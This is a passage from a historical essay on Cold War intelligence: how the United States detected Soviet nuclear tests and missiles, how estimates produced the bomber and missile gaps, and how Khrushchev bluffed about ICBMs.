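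Domestic politics could also explain much of what happened. Kennedy had attacked the Republicans for falling behind, and he would have been open to the same attack in 1964. Barnhart treats party competition as intensifying the prestige race, but the evidence does not show how much Kennedy would have spent on foreign opinion if no election had depended on it. The presidents' own beliefs mattered too. The think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the change in policy to their different views of prestige, which Eisenhower regarded as a kind of vanity. Both men knew the foreign poll results, but only Kennedy was willing to pay for a Moon landing.

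Soviet motives, which Barnhart does not examine in detail, were less deliberate than Americans assumed. Korolev and his colleagues pushed for the first satellite, and Khrushchev expected "just another Korolev rocket launch" until he saw the reaction abroad. Cross (2022), in *International Cooperation during the Space Race*, writes that the countries involved also tried hard to cooperate. Kennedy proposed a joint Moon trip to Khrushchev in June 1961, less than two weeks after his speech to Congress, and made the offer publicly at the United Nations in 1963. He may have expected a refusal, but he would have had little reason to ask twice if he cared only about beating the Russians.

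## How each side detected the other's tests and missiles

The Soviet government announced Sputnik and Gagarin's flight because it wanted the credit. It kept quiet about its first atomic bomb and the number and location of its missiles. American officials had to learn about them from outside a very large, closed country. They could detect a nuclear explosion by 1949, but they could not follow an intercontinental missile in flight until the end of the 1950s or search properly for finished weapons until they had satellites.

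### The filter papers of September 1949

A nuclear bomb that explodes in the air leaves a cloud of radioactive dust, which the wind can carry for thousands of kilometres. In September 1947 Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, ordered the air force to set up a system for detecting foreign tests. By the spring of 1949 its weather planes were carrying paper filters on routine flights to catch the dust.

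Few officials thought detecting a Soviet test was urgent. According to Burr (2009), the intelligence agencies thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Defense Department's research board cut the detection programme's initial request from $30 million to $6 million.

On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska. One of its filters, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave 85 counts a minute on a Geiger counter. Northrup and Rock, who described the episode in the CIA's classified journal, note that the air force had lowered the alert threshold from 100 counts to 50 a month before. A second filter gave 153, so the cloud would probably have triggered an alert under the old threshold too. This was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had all come from natural causes such as earthquakes.

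Over the next two weeks the air force flew 92 special missions and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Splitting atoms produces a mixture of substances that decay at different rates, so chemists can tell its age from the proportions that remain. They combined this age with weather records to trace the cloud back to an explosion in Soviet Asia in the last days of August. The dust also showed that the bomb had used plutonium. The Navy later separated plutonium from rainwater it had collected on Kodiak Island, Alaska, and its composition ruled out a reactor accident.

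Meanwhile, the research board ordered the air force to stop spending money on the system, and the board's chairman reversed the order only after being persuaded.

At first, analysts found no trace of the explosion in seismic or acoustic records. When they looked again, they found weak acoustic signals at two stations, which they used to locate the test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and estimate its yield at about 20 kilotons.

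The director of the CIA told Truman on 9 September of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, according to Foreign Policy. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September, twenty-five days after it took place. His staff had considered waiting a few days for more analysis, but released the statement at once when they heard that a rumour was about to reach the newspapers. Three days before the announcement, CIA analysts had produced a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

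### What fallout showed about the layer cake

Fallout can also reveal much about how a bomb works. According to History News Network's *A Hydrogen Bomb by Any Other Name*, analysts can tell from the isotopes whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium, whether fusion took place as well as fission, and whether the two reactions began close together or apart.

After the Soviet test of August 1953, the U.S. government gave the laboratory results on the bomb's dust to a panel of four physicists: Bethe, Fermi, Richard Garwin and Lothar Nordheim. Within weeks they had worked out that the bomb used highly enriched uranium and no plutonium. Wellerstein and Geist report that the panel also estimated the amount of uranium and the share of the energy that came from fusion. Bethe later said the analysis had also made clear that the bomb had a single stage and was built in layers. American officials learned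 from this work that the Soviet Union did not yet have a weapon like Mike.

The panel had less evidence for its judgments about what the Soviet Union could do next. It was roughly right that layer cakes would be hard to enlarge, but it may have relied on earlier American work on the similar Alarm Clock design. Dust from one device could not reveal plans for other devices or the makeup of the version meant for the armed forces, which used two to three times as much tritium and uranium-235 as the device the panel had studied and would probably have been much more powerful.

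### Sound, tremors and radio pulses

By 1958 the Americans had added three other methods to the filters. In *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, Lay (1958) circulated the air force detection office's detailed description of the system, written for another panel under Bethe.

A large explosion sends out a pressure wave too low in pitch to hear. Each of the ten acoustic stations around the Soviet Union had four microphones, one at each corner of a square about 10 to 16 kilometres across. The order in which the wave reached the microphones showed its direction, and directions from several stations showed where the explosion had occurred. Engineers attached each microphone to a 1,000-foot pipe with an opening every five feet, which evened out wind noise. In the late 1940s, Oppenheimer's committee on the research board had refused to fund acoustic work because it saw little promise in the method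 at long range.

The seismic stations recorded ground tremors. The electromagnetic stations recorded the radio pulse from an explosion, but also millions of lightning flashes that produced similar signals. Analysts therefore searched these recordings only when they already knew from another method roughly when to look. The pulse was still useful because it gave the exact moment of the explosion. The tremor showed when the blast hit the ground, so analysts could calculate how high the bomb had exploded from the delay between the two.

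| Method | Time of explosion | Location | Yield | Soviet tests detected, of 48 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air sampling | Within about 3 days in 1949 | Traced back from the winds | – | 44 |
| Acoustic | Within 5 to 10 minutes | Within about 160 km | Within 15–20% if large, a factor of 2 if small | 42 |
| Seismic | Within half a second | Within 3 to 8 km | Very rough | 21 |
| Electromagnetic | Within a twentieth of a second | Direction to within 3 degrees | – | 18 |

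The last column comes from adding up the air force's list of tests. It cannot show how many tests the Americans missed, because the list includes only those they knew about. It also understates how well the electromagnetic method worked, because that method had only four stations before 1957 and none before 1954.

The air force thought it would almost certainly detect any Soviet explosion of 10 kilotons or more in the lower atmosphere, but only about 30% of those as small as 3 kilotons. All ten known Soviet tests of 750 kilotons or more had each been detected by at least three methods. The Soviet Union therefore had almost no chance of secretly testing a full-sized hydrogen bomb over its own territory, which supports the assumption behind Bush's 1952 proposal for a test ban.

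The system was much worse at detecting tests that were underground or far from the Soviet Union. Seismic stations could detect an underground explosion but could not prove that it was nuclear. They already recorded about 75 large disturbances a year in the Soviet Union that analysts could not identify as either natural or man-made. Britain's tests of twelve bombs in Australia inadvertently showed the limits of the system's range. Britain told the Americans the time and place in advance, but American aircraft, seismic stations and radio receivers detected none of the tests, and microphones detected only six. The air force admitted that it might miss even a megaton explosion in the far south.

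### Following missiles by radar and radio

A missile test is much harder to detect from a distance than a nuclear one. The Americans' first information about Soviet missiles came from German rocket engineers whom the Soviet Union had taken east after the war and later sent home. According to *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David 2020), the Germans were of limited help because Soviet engineers had a separate missile programme that the Germans never saw, and no missile the Germans had worked on entered service.

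By the early 1950s the Americans were also listening to Soviet radio messages. In 1955 they learned from these messages that builders were pouring huge amounts of concrete at Tyuratam, and that another site was under construction at Klyuchi, on the Kamchatka peninsula. The two sites turned out to be the ends of the test range for the R-7.

Radar could measure the flights themselves, but an echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling a radar's range takes sixteen times the power. Nobody had yet built an operational radar that could watch a test range from another country. General Electric was given nine months to build one at Diyarbakir in eastern Turkey and, according to Zabetakis and Peterson's *The Diyarbkir Radar*, missed the deadline by fifteen minutes. The radar detected its first Soviet missile on 15 June 1955 and had made 508 sightings by March 1964.

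The radar sent out several fixed beams over Kapustin Yar, the test range near Stalingrad, and detected objects that flew through them. The delay of the echo gave an object's distance to within about nine kilometres, and the change in the echo's frequency gave its speed towards or away from the radar. Analysts in Ohio then fitted an ellipse to the measurements. If the ellipse met the Earth's surface, the object was a missile and the meeting point showed roughly where it would land; otherwise it was a satellite. In the summer of 1957 this method revealed a new missile that flew about 1,760 kilometres, well beyond the range of the earlier ones. The Americans could not measure a missile's size or shape from Diyarbakir until they added a second radar there in 1964.

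The R-7 flew from Tyuratam, some 1,300 kilometres further east, where no American instrument could track a launch in August 1957. American officials learned of the first successful flight five days later, from the Soviet announcement. They heard about the second because Khrushchev mentioned it to a visiting French politician, Édouard Daladier. The CIA's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (18 September 1957) said only that the Soviet Union had "probably" tested two ICBMs. It dated the first to 21 August, so American officials apparently did not know about the R-7s that had failed in May and July.

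Intercepted messages gave some warning of launches, but they were hard to interpret. In November 1957 the Americans listened to weeks of practice countdowns at Tyuratam and expected another satellite or missile launch, but the R-7 did not fly again until the end of January.

They could learn more from telemetry, the measurements that a missile on a test flight radios to its engineers, such as engine pressure, valve positions and acceleration. Anyone with a suitable receiver in the right place can record the signal, and Soviet engineers of the time did not encrypt theirs. But David finds no sign that the Americans collected any Soviet telemetry before 1958. The Black Vault's *The Soviet Land-Based Ballistic Missile Program, 1945-1972* explains that American eavesdroppers had built their equipment for ordinary communications at lower frequencies, and it could not handle signals from a fast-moving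 missile.

*The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story* (Bernard, 2004) quotes a description of raw missile telemetry as "noisy, degraded, incomplete". The signal carried many measurements at once without labels, so analysts had to work out which line came from a fuel tank and which from a rudder. They could then start to estimate how powerful the engines were and how much the missile could lift. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016) adds that no single type of sensor could provide all the information they needed. By the end of the 1950s, the United States also had a radar on Shemya, an island off Alaska, that could track Soviet test missiles as they came down on Kamchatka.

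### Photographs from aircraft and satellites

Radar and radio were useful only while a missile was flying. To find launch sites and factories, the Americans had to photograph them. In 1954 Eisenhower approved the U-2, an aircraft that flew higher than any fighter could. Officials hoped that Soviet radar would not detect it for several years, but the radar tracked the first flights over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and Moscow protested. Eisenhower knew how provocative the flights were, so he decided on each one himself and often refused.

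The U-2 took excellent photographs, but they covered very little of the Soviet Union. On 5 August 1957 a U-2 pilot searched for Tyuratam, but the planners did not know its exact location, and he could photograph it only at an angle. Another U-2 flew directly over it on 28 August, a week after the R-7's first success. The pictures showed one finished launch area and another that was probably under construction. No U-2 photographed Tyuratam again until 1959. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 whose route would have taken it over Plesetsk, where the first operational R-7s stood, and Eisenhower stopped the flights over the Soviet Union.

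The Corona satellite, which Killian and Land had proposed to Eisenhower in 1958, took over that August. An aircraft caught its film capsule in mid-air as it parachuted down. After more than a year of failures, the first successful mission brought back pictures of more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The satellites remained unreliable, and the Americans recovered only eleven of the sixteen film capsules they launched between October 1960 and January 1962.

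Published figures for the smallest object an analyst could hope to make out in the first Corona pictures range from about 7.5 to 13 metres. A year or two later, cameras could show objects about 3 metres across in good conditions. The U-2's photographs were much sharper. Analysts could use Corona's pictures to find a missile base with its railway, roads and launch pads, but not to count missiles inside a building or tell whether they worked. Clouds also hid much of the country.

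Corona's main advantage was the area it covered. When a U-2 pilot found no missile bases, analysts learned only that there were none along his route. Once several satellites had photographed most of the places where a base could be, analysts who found few in the pictures had good reason to think that few existed.

### What Moscow could see

The Soviet Union had the better spies in the 1940s. Fuchs and two other sources at Los Alamos, Ted Hall and David Greenglass, gave it a good understanding of the plutonium bomb, and Burr thinks this saved it a year or two. But Soviet leaders did not know in 1949 that the Americans could detect a test, and Truman's announcement that they had detected one probably stunned them. They had wanted to keep the bomb secret so that the United States would not speed up its own programme. Spies at the British Embassy eventually told them how the Americans had detected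 the test.

Soviet scientists were slow to develop similar methods. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after an American hydrogen bomb test to look for traces of the bomb, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down a drain. The Soviet Union also had no working photographic satellite until 1962.

The Soviet Union needed instruments for detecting tests and missiles less than the United States did. The American government published a technical history of its atomic bomb project in August 1945, and newspapers were reporting the argument over the hydrogen bomb by the end of 1949. The first Atlas missiles blew up within sight of Florida's beaches. Members of Congress questioned generals about missile budgets in hearings whose transcripts were public, and local papers reported where the air force was building its bases. A Soviet official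 could learn from public sources roughly how many missiles the United States planned to have.

But the Americans kept their bomb designs and war plans secret, and Soviet readers could misunderstand what they found. Korolev took the title of a conference paper as a sign that an American satellite launch was imminent, and Beria thought the Mike device was a kind of layer-cake design. Soviet readers could learn much more from open sources about the size of American forces than about their technology. The Americans had the opposite problem. By 1953 they could work out the design of a Soviet bomb from its debris, but they had no idea how many bombs the Soviet Union had.

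### Why weapons were harder to find than tests

An explosion in the atmosphere sends dust and sound across borders, so observers can detect it without knowing in advance where it will happen. A missile flight gives off weaker signals, but a radar in the right place can detect them. A factory or a missile in its shed gives off almost nothing detectable from abroad, so the only ways to find one were to search the territory, overhear someone talking about it, or recruit someone who had been inside.

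Analysts knew a good deal about Soviet tests but had to guess about deployment. They reported in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* that the Soviet Union had fired a missile with a range of about 1,300 kilometres roughly twice a month since 1955, but they could say only that it "probably became operational in 1956". David describes a 1957 memo in which the government's missile intelligence committee admitted that it had almost no data on missile factories or what they could produce.

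Quick detection made it very hard for either country to build up a secret lead in tested bombs, and left less time to exploit any lead. It also gave the side that detected a test a reason to hurry. If nobody had flown filters over the Pacific in 1949, American leaders might have gone on believing in their monopoly, possibly until 1953, when their analysts expected it to end. Just over four months after announcing the Soviet test, Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb programme to continue, and in April 1950 his officials proposed an enormous rise in military spending in the report NSC 68. Stalin had feared a reaction of this kind.

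The Americans dated the first Soviet atomic explosion to within a few days, but they did not know what weapons the Soviet Union had, which made it easy to assume the worst. In October 1949, within weeks of learning about the test, air force intelligence reported that the Soviet Union could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States and fly the bombers home. But Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs even at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953.

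American agencies also underestimated the Soviet Union at times, and had expected its first bomb much later than it came. But officials could expect trouble for underestimating it. When the CIA's director told a congressional committee in October 1949 that he had been wrong by only a few months, Senator Eugene Millikin called the error a "very bad mis-estimate". After that, analysts who had to guess how many weapons the Soviet Union was hiding had good reason to guess high.

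## How American estimates produced the missile gap

From late 1957 until the summer of 1961, many American officials, journalists and politicians believed that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more ICBMs than the United States, a disparity they called the missile gap. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had only four R-7 launchers in service and two more pads at its test range. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, describes Soviet missiles as the most critical and elusive problem of the agency's first twenty years of strategic research.

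### The bomber gap

American analysts had already made a similar mistake about bombers. In the usual account, Soviet pilots flew ten new long-range jets, which the Americans called Bisons, over an air show near Moscow in July 1955, then turned around out of sight and came back with eight more. Foreign observers counted 28 aircraft instead of 18. Some Western analysts projected a fleet of 800 by 1960. A year later a U-2 photographed about thirty Bisons on one airfield. Analysts assumed other bases had them too, but these seem to have been nearly all the Bisons there were.

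In November 1957 the intelligence agencies still expected the Soviet Union to have more than 600 heavy bombers by the mid-1960s, but they soon lowered the forecast. In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, John Eisenhower, the president's son and aide, compared that year's general estimate with the next one and found them broadly consistent except on long-range bombers. The agencies could correct this error fairly quickly because they had plenty of evidence about aircraft factories and air force units. The CIA (1961) explained in an annex on its methods that its missile figures depended much more on indirect evidence and on ideas about how Soviet planners thought.

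### From factory capacity to 500 missiles

A National Intelligence Estimate is the agreed judgement of the American intelligence agencies on a subject, with dissents in footnotes. Before Sputnik, the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have its first usable ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. In December 1957 they moved this forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the briefing notes in the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). The original forecast was more accurate, since the R-7 entered service in January 1960.

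When the agencies changed the date, they knew of four launches from Tyuratam, two of which had put satellites into orbit. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy thought the other two had been rehearsals for the satellite launches and that proper missile testing had not begun.

The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) also considered how quickly the Soviet Union could build missiles in quantity. The agencies admitted that they did not know which factories were making ICBMs and had no direct evidence of preparations for mass production. They therefore picked a round figure of 500 missiles and asked whether Soviet industry could build them. They assumed that production could rise to about 40 missiles a month and estimated that the crews would need some 28,000 men. One version put the missiles on 50 trains, each with 110 to 120 railway cars. They estimated the cost at $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion,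 which they thought the Soviet economy could easily afford. They concluded that the Soviet Union could probably have 100 ICBMs one year after its first ten, and 500 two or three years after its first ten.

This was a reasonable way to find out whether the Soviet Union could build 500 missiles. Treating it as a forecast also required believing that Soviet leaders wanted that many of this particular missile as soon as possible. The agencies did believe that Soviet leaders wanted a large force quickly. In August 1958 they repeated the figures of 100 and 500 in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. In a footnote, they explained that they had chosen the numbers arbitrarily to measure Soviet capacity, not to estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would probably want.

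American analysts also underestimated the weight of the R-7's warhead. They considered 5,000 pounds possible but preferred a figure of 2,000, partly because a heavier load would make the missile so awkward to move and launch. The actual load was about 12,000 pounds, and the R-7 was as awkward to move and launch as their reasoning implied.

### The pause in testing

In December 1957 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to need 20 to 50 test flights, up to three or four a month, before the missile was ready. By August 1958 they had counted only four to six missiles fired down the test range. Missile tests then nearly stopped for several months while Korolev used R-7s for attempts to reach the Moon.

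Soviet engineers might have paused testing because they had run into trouble, which would delay deployment, or because they were satisfied with the missile and ready to manufacture it. In November 1958, a CIA (1958) paper described the Soviet threat up to then as "largely psychological" and estimated that about ten missiles would probably be usable in 1959. The CIA's representative added that the Soviet Union might already have a few for an emergency.

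Testing picked up again early in 1959. Like the earlier pause, this could mean that the missile was finished. In a later estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, the agencies cited the faster rate as a main reason for thinking mass production had begun, although they had found no launch site outside the test range.

The disagreement continued for years. By June 1961 the Soviet Union had made about 35 generally successful test flights, fewer than one a month. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agencies conceded that this record could fit a steady build-up since January 1960, an uneven one, or no complete weapon system during 1960.

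### The estimates compared

In early 1960 the agencies began basing their main figure on what they thought Soviet planners would want, instead of on what Soviet factories could make. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* estimated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. The agencies saw no sign of the crash programme this would have required. They settled on 140 to 200 missiles, a force they thought would deter an American attack and could strike first if war seemed unavoidable.

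By August, American estimators had decided that such calculations varied too much to be a reliable guide. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* described three possible Soviet programmes instead, and each agency chose the one it found most likely. The figures these programmes implied for mid-1961 appear in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

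The table gives missiles for the first two estimates and launchers for the rest. The two counts are not directly comparable, since the 1957 plan for 500 missiles involved only 250 launchers. The last column leaves out the test range. A dash means the service recorded no separate figure.

| Estimate | Forecast for | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
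| December 1957 | Mid-1958 to mid-1959 | Up to 10 | – | – | 0 |
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 500 | – | – | Fewer than 30 |
| August 1958 | 1960 | 100 | – | – | 4 |
| August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 | – | – | 10 to 30 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 (CIA) | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 4 |
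| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | – | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | – | 30 to 80 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 (CIA) | 700 | 200 | 30 to 80 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 30 to 80 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | 250 | – | 30 to 80 |

In February 1960, the services gave similar estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961, and even the lowest was about 35 times too high. That summer they disagreed more, about how to interpret the continuing failure to find any missiles. The Army's intelligence chief complained in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that his colleagues were producing an unrealistic overestimate by rejecting it as insufficient.

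The Army and Navy set out their case more fully in June 1961. They argued that the Soviet missile was so big and dependent on railways that American intelligence would have noticed any large programme to build launchers for it. They also pointed out that in earlier missile programmes Soviet engineers had built a trial launch site at the test range before or while building operational ones, and no such site for the ICBM had appeared until 1960.

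The Air Force's intelligence chief thought the missing evidence showed how good Soviet security was, and that the secrecy showed how important the missiles were. He claimed to have reasonably good evidence of 10 to 15 operational complexes, and was considering about twenty more areas. He wrote that if some of these suspicions proved mistaken, others would "undoubtedly" replace them, so no search could have refuted his claim.

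The agreed figure of 50 to 100 launchers lay between these positions, and it too was mostly an allowance for launchers nobody had seen. The agencies thought they had reasonably good evidence for two to four complexes, each probably with four or six launchers. That makes 8 to 24 launchers, almost the same as the estimate they adopted in September. They reached 50 to 100 by judging how fast the programme was moving and guessing how much they had missed.

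### How much an empty photograph proves

A simple calculation shows when a failed search should have changed their minds. Suppose aircraft have photographed a share *c* of the territory at random, and analysts would recognise any missile site in the pictures. The chance of missing a particular site is 1 − *c*. If there are *N* sites in unrelated places, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *c*) to the power *N*.

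| Number of sites | 10% of territory photographed | 30% photographed | 50% photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 66% | 24% | 6% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 7% | 0.01% | Practically zero |

If there were ten sites and a tenth of the country had been photographed, analysts would have about a one in three chance of missing them all. If the photographs showed no sites, someone who had thought ten sites as likely as one should then consider one site about two and a half times as likely. If the photographs covered half of the country, that person should consider one site about 500 times as likely. The Air Force could therefore reasonably dismiss the absence of sites in U-2 photographs in 1959, but not the much wider satellite coverage of 1961.

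Planners sent the real flights along railways and towards places they already suspected, rather than at random. Before mid-1960 they also had reason to concentrate on the north-west and the Far East, because American analysts thought the early missile could not reach all of the United States from further inside the Soviet Union. If the planners guessed well, they would have learned more from a few flights than the formula suggests.

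Other circumstances made the pictures less informative. Cloud and air defences could keep aircraft away from the places analysts most needed to see. A photograph from 1957 could not show a site built in 1959. Sites might be close together, so a flight that missed one was more likely to miss the others. Analysts had little idea what an operational site looked like until a probable model for one appeared at the test range in 1960.

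By September 1961, American analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to put ICBMs, mainly thanks to the Corona satellites. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lists five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places the analysts had not suspected. Many of the places they had suspected were empty. If the unseen areas were similar, there would be fewer than ten complexes in all, some still under construction. The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to wait for a better missile. The Air Force still dissented, but it cut its ICBM figure for mid-1961 from at least 120 to about 50.

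### Gaither, Alsop and Kennedy

The public argument began before the agencies produced their figure of 500. In November 1957, four days after Sputnik 2, a panel named after its first chairman, the lawyer Rowan Gaither, gave Eisenhower a secret report on how well the United States could survive a nuclear attack. The panel warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy American bombers on their bases. It recommended planning for 600 ICBMs rather than 80 and spending about $25 billion on fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected much of this and refused to publish the report, but newspapers had printed its main points by Christmas.

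The Gaither panel was right that the bombers were exposed, and a small number of missiles could have threatened some of them. But journalists and politicians found it easier to compare total numbers of missiles. Joseph Alsop, a widely read columnist with good sources in the government, wrote in October 1959 that, according to secret intelligence, the Soviet Union would have as many as 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, when the United States would have 130. At the end of 1963, the Soviet Union actually had 80 and the United States had 597. Alsop's Soviet figure was more than twice what even the Air Force forecast a few months later. He also treated the American programme as fixed but assumed the Soviet one would grow as fast as anyone feared.

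John Kennedy, then a senator, used the phrase "missile gap" in August 1958 and made it a theme of his presidential campaign. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who also wanted the Democratic nomination, made the same claim. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, told Congress that the new intelligence figures showed what the Soviet Union would probably build, whereas the old ones had shown what it could build. The new method was better, but it produced lower numbers at the start of an election year, and Symington accused the administration of manipulating intelligence to mislead the public.

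Kennedy received official briefings during the campaign, including one from Allen Dulles in July 1960. In *Of myths and missiles*, the space historian Day rejects the story that officials kept Kennedy uninformed until he became president. He contrasts Air Force claims of hundreds of missiles with CIA analysts' estimates of no more than a dozen. That contrast overstates the difference in the summer of 1960. Dulles's preferred forecast on 1 August, about a week after he briefed Kennedy, still implied about 150 Soviet launchers by the middle of 1961.

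According to Dulles's own record, he referred Kennedy to the Defense Department when Kennedy asked about the missile race. Even a complete briefing would have told Kennedy that the agencies disagreed and that nobody had found a missile base, but not that the gap was imaginary. Kennedy had good reason to doubt the highest figures but kept using the issue. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that Kennedy consistently misdescribed the strategic trends, but Thielmann is judging him partly by numbers that came out later.

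Eisenhower said in his last message to Congress, in January 1961, that the missile gap showed every sign of being a fiction. On 6 February McNamara, who had just taken over the Defense Department and had been studying satellite photographs, told reporters in what he thought was a private briefing that any gap was in America's favour. Newspapers reported this at once, and the White House replied that it had not finished reviewing the question. McNamara had reached his conclusion before the intelligence agencies, which four months later still credited the Soviet Union with 50 to 100 launchers.

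### Uncertainty and interest

Roy Licklider wrote about the controversy in 1970 without access to the secret estimates, many of which later historians could read. Peter Roman, in *Eisenhower and the Missile Gap* (1995), looks closely at how the agencies made their forecasts and how the administration used them. Christopher Preble, in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004), gives more weight to electoral politics and the economic appeal of higher military spending. The two approaches are compatible, since analysts could have made an honest mistake about Soviet missiles that politicians found useful.

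The services' forecasts closely followed their interests. The Air Force, which wanted money for bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for the same budget, gave the lowest. The Army and Navy's forecast for mid-1961 became accurate only at the last moment. A year earlier they had expected 50 Soviet launchers, more than ten times the real number, although they had nothing to gain from strengthening the Air Force's case.

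The State Department did not buy missiles, so its estimates are a better test of whether an agency's interest in buying them inflated the count. In June 1961 its intelligence chief put the Soviet force at 75 to 125 launchers, higher than the CIA did, and thought it could be as large as 200. He argued that policymakers needed to know the largest force the evidence allowed, even if it was not the most likely one. That was reasonable for planning against a possible attack, provided policymakers kept the largest possible figure separate from the most likely one.

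In September 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet force had 10 to 25 launchers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* says the 1961 estimate was exactly four missiles, relying on Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon adviser. It also blames officials for sidelining the Army and Navy. The two services' views were printed at length in June, but the agencies gave them less weight than they deserved.

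The CIA defended itself in *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), which conceded that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it. It blamed the shock of Soviet successes and the public habit of comparing possible Soviet missiles with planned American ones. The CIA's more recent *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The complaint about unlike comparisons is fair, but the agencies had made such comparisons easy by publishing figures for Soviet capacity next to dates and putting the warning in a footnote that most people would never see.

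American analysts underestimated some Soviet forces, which suggests that they weren't simply trying to frighten Congress. In September 1961 they admitted that Soviet planners apparently wanted more medium-range missiles, the kind aimed at Europe, than the analysts had supposed. Wohlstetter (1974) showed that the United States later underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy, and did so for much longer than the missile gap had lasted. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, analysts in the 1960s had not understood how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the American force. They may have been overcorrecting for the missile gap. Both during the missile gap and afterward, analysts guessed wrong about what Soviet leaders wanted.

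## Khrushchev's missile bluff and its exposure in 1961

Khrushchev did much to make American analysts overestimate the Soviet missile force. From 1957 to 1961 he boasted about intercontinental missiles, but the force did not exist for the first two years and then consisted of a few R-7s. In *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, Horelick and Rush (1965) described this as an attempt to deceive the West for political gain and compared Soviet leaders' threats with their actual capabilities.

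### What Khrushchev said and what he had

Soviet leaders threatened other countries with rockets before they had an ICBM. In November 1956, when Britain, France and Israel were fighting Egypt over the Suez Canal, the Soviet prime minister, Nikolai Bulganin, asked the British and French governments how they would feel if a stronger country attacked them with rockets. The only Soviet nuclear missile in service, a version of the R-5, had a range of about 1,200 kilometres, too short to reach London from Soviet territory. Britain and France accepted a ceasefire the next day, mainly because of American pressure on the British pound, but Khrushchev seems to have believed that the threat had worked.

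| Date | What Khrushchev claimed | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | "The absolute weapon" | Two long test flights and two satellites |
| December 1958 | Missiles to deliver hydrogen bombs anywhere | No ICBM in service |
| February 1959 | "Serial production" of ICBMs | A factory at work, but no missile in service |
| January 1960 | A lead of "several years" in mass-producing them | One operational pad, a month old, besides the test range |

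The claim of February 1959 was true in a narrow sense, because a factory at Kuibyshev had begun to build R-7s, but foreign listeners could easily take it to mean that military units were receiving them. Khrushchev also told Senator Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota in December 1958 that he had a rocket with a range of 9,000 miles and nowhere to test it. The R-7's range was about 60% of that. According to Weapons and Warfare, Khrushchev then circled Minneapolis on a map so that he would remember to spare it.

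The same site quotes Khrushchev's best-known boast, that missiles were coming out "like sausages from a machine", but gives no date for it. His son Sergei, a missile engineer, later recalled asking him how he could say this when the country had only two or three missiles. Khrushchev answered that the number did not matter as long as the Americans believed in Soviet strength and did not attack.

Khrushchev was more careful than his boast about turning out missiles like sausages suggests. In *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy*, the CIA analysts Gallagher and Southard (1960) collected his statements on war and found that he had never claimed a large enough advantage to win one. After a long conversation with him in October 1958, the journalist Walter Lippmann thought Khrushchev believed that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could defeat the other. Khrushchev's confidence rested on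 shorter-range missiles aimed at Western Europe and Turkey. But Gallagher and Southard still opened their study by taking "the rapid growth of Soviet ICBM capabilities" for granted, five weeks after builders had finished the first launch pad at Plesetsk.

### What he wanted from it

Khrushchev himself gave one reason for his boasts at a party congress in February 1959. Neil McElroy, the American defense secretary, had said that the United States could attack from bases in allied countries, while the Soviet Union would have to rely on rockets fired from its own territory. Khrushchev said that a country might be tempted to start a war if it thought its opponent could not hit back. He had an obvious interest in describing a boast as a precaution, but the fear was reasonable. American bombers far outnumbered Soviet ones, and it would have been risky to admit that there were no missiles to make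 up the difference.

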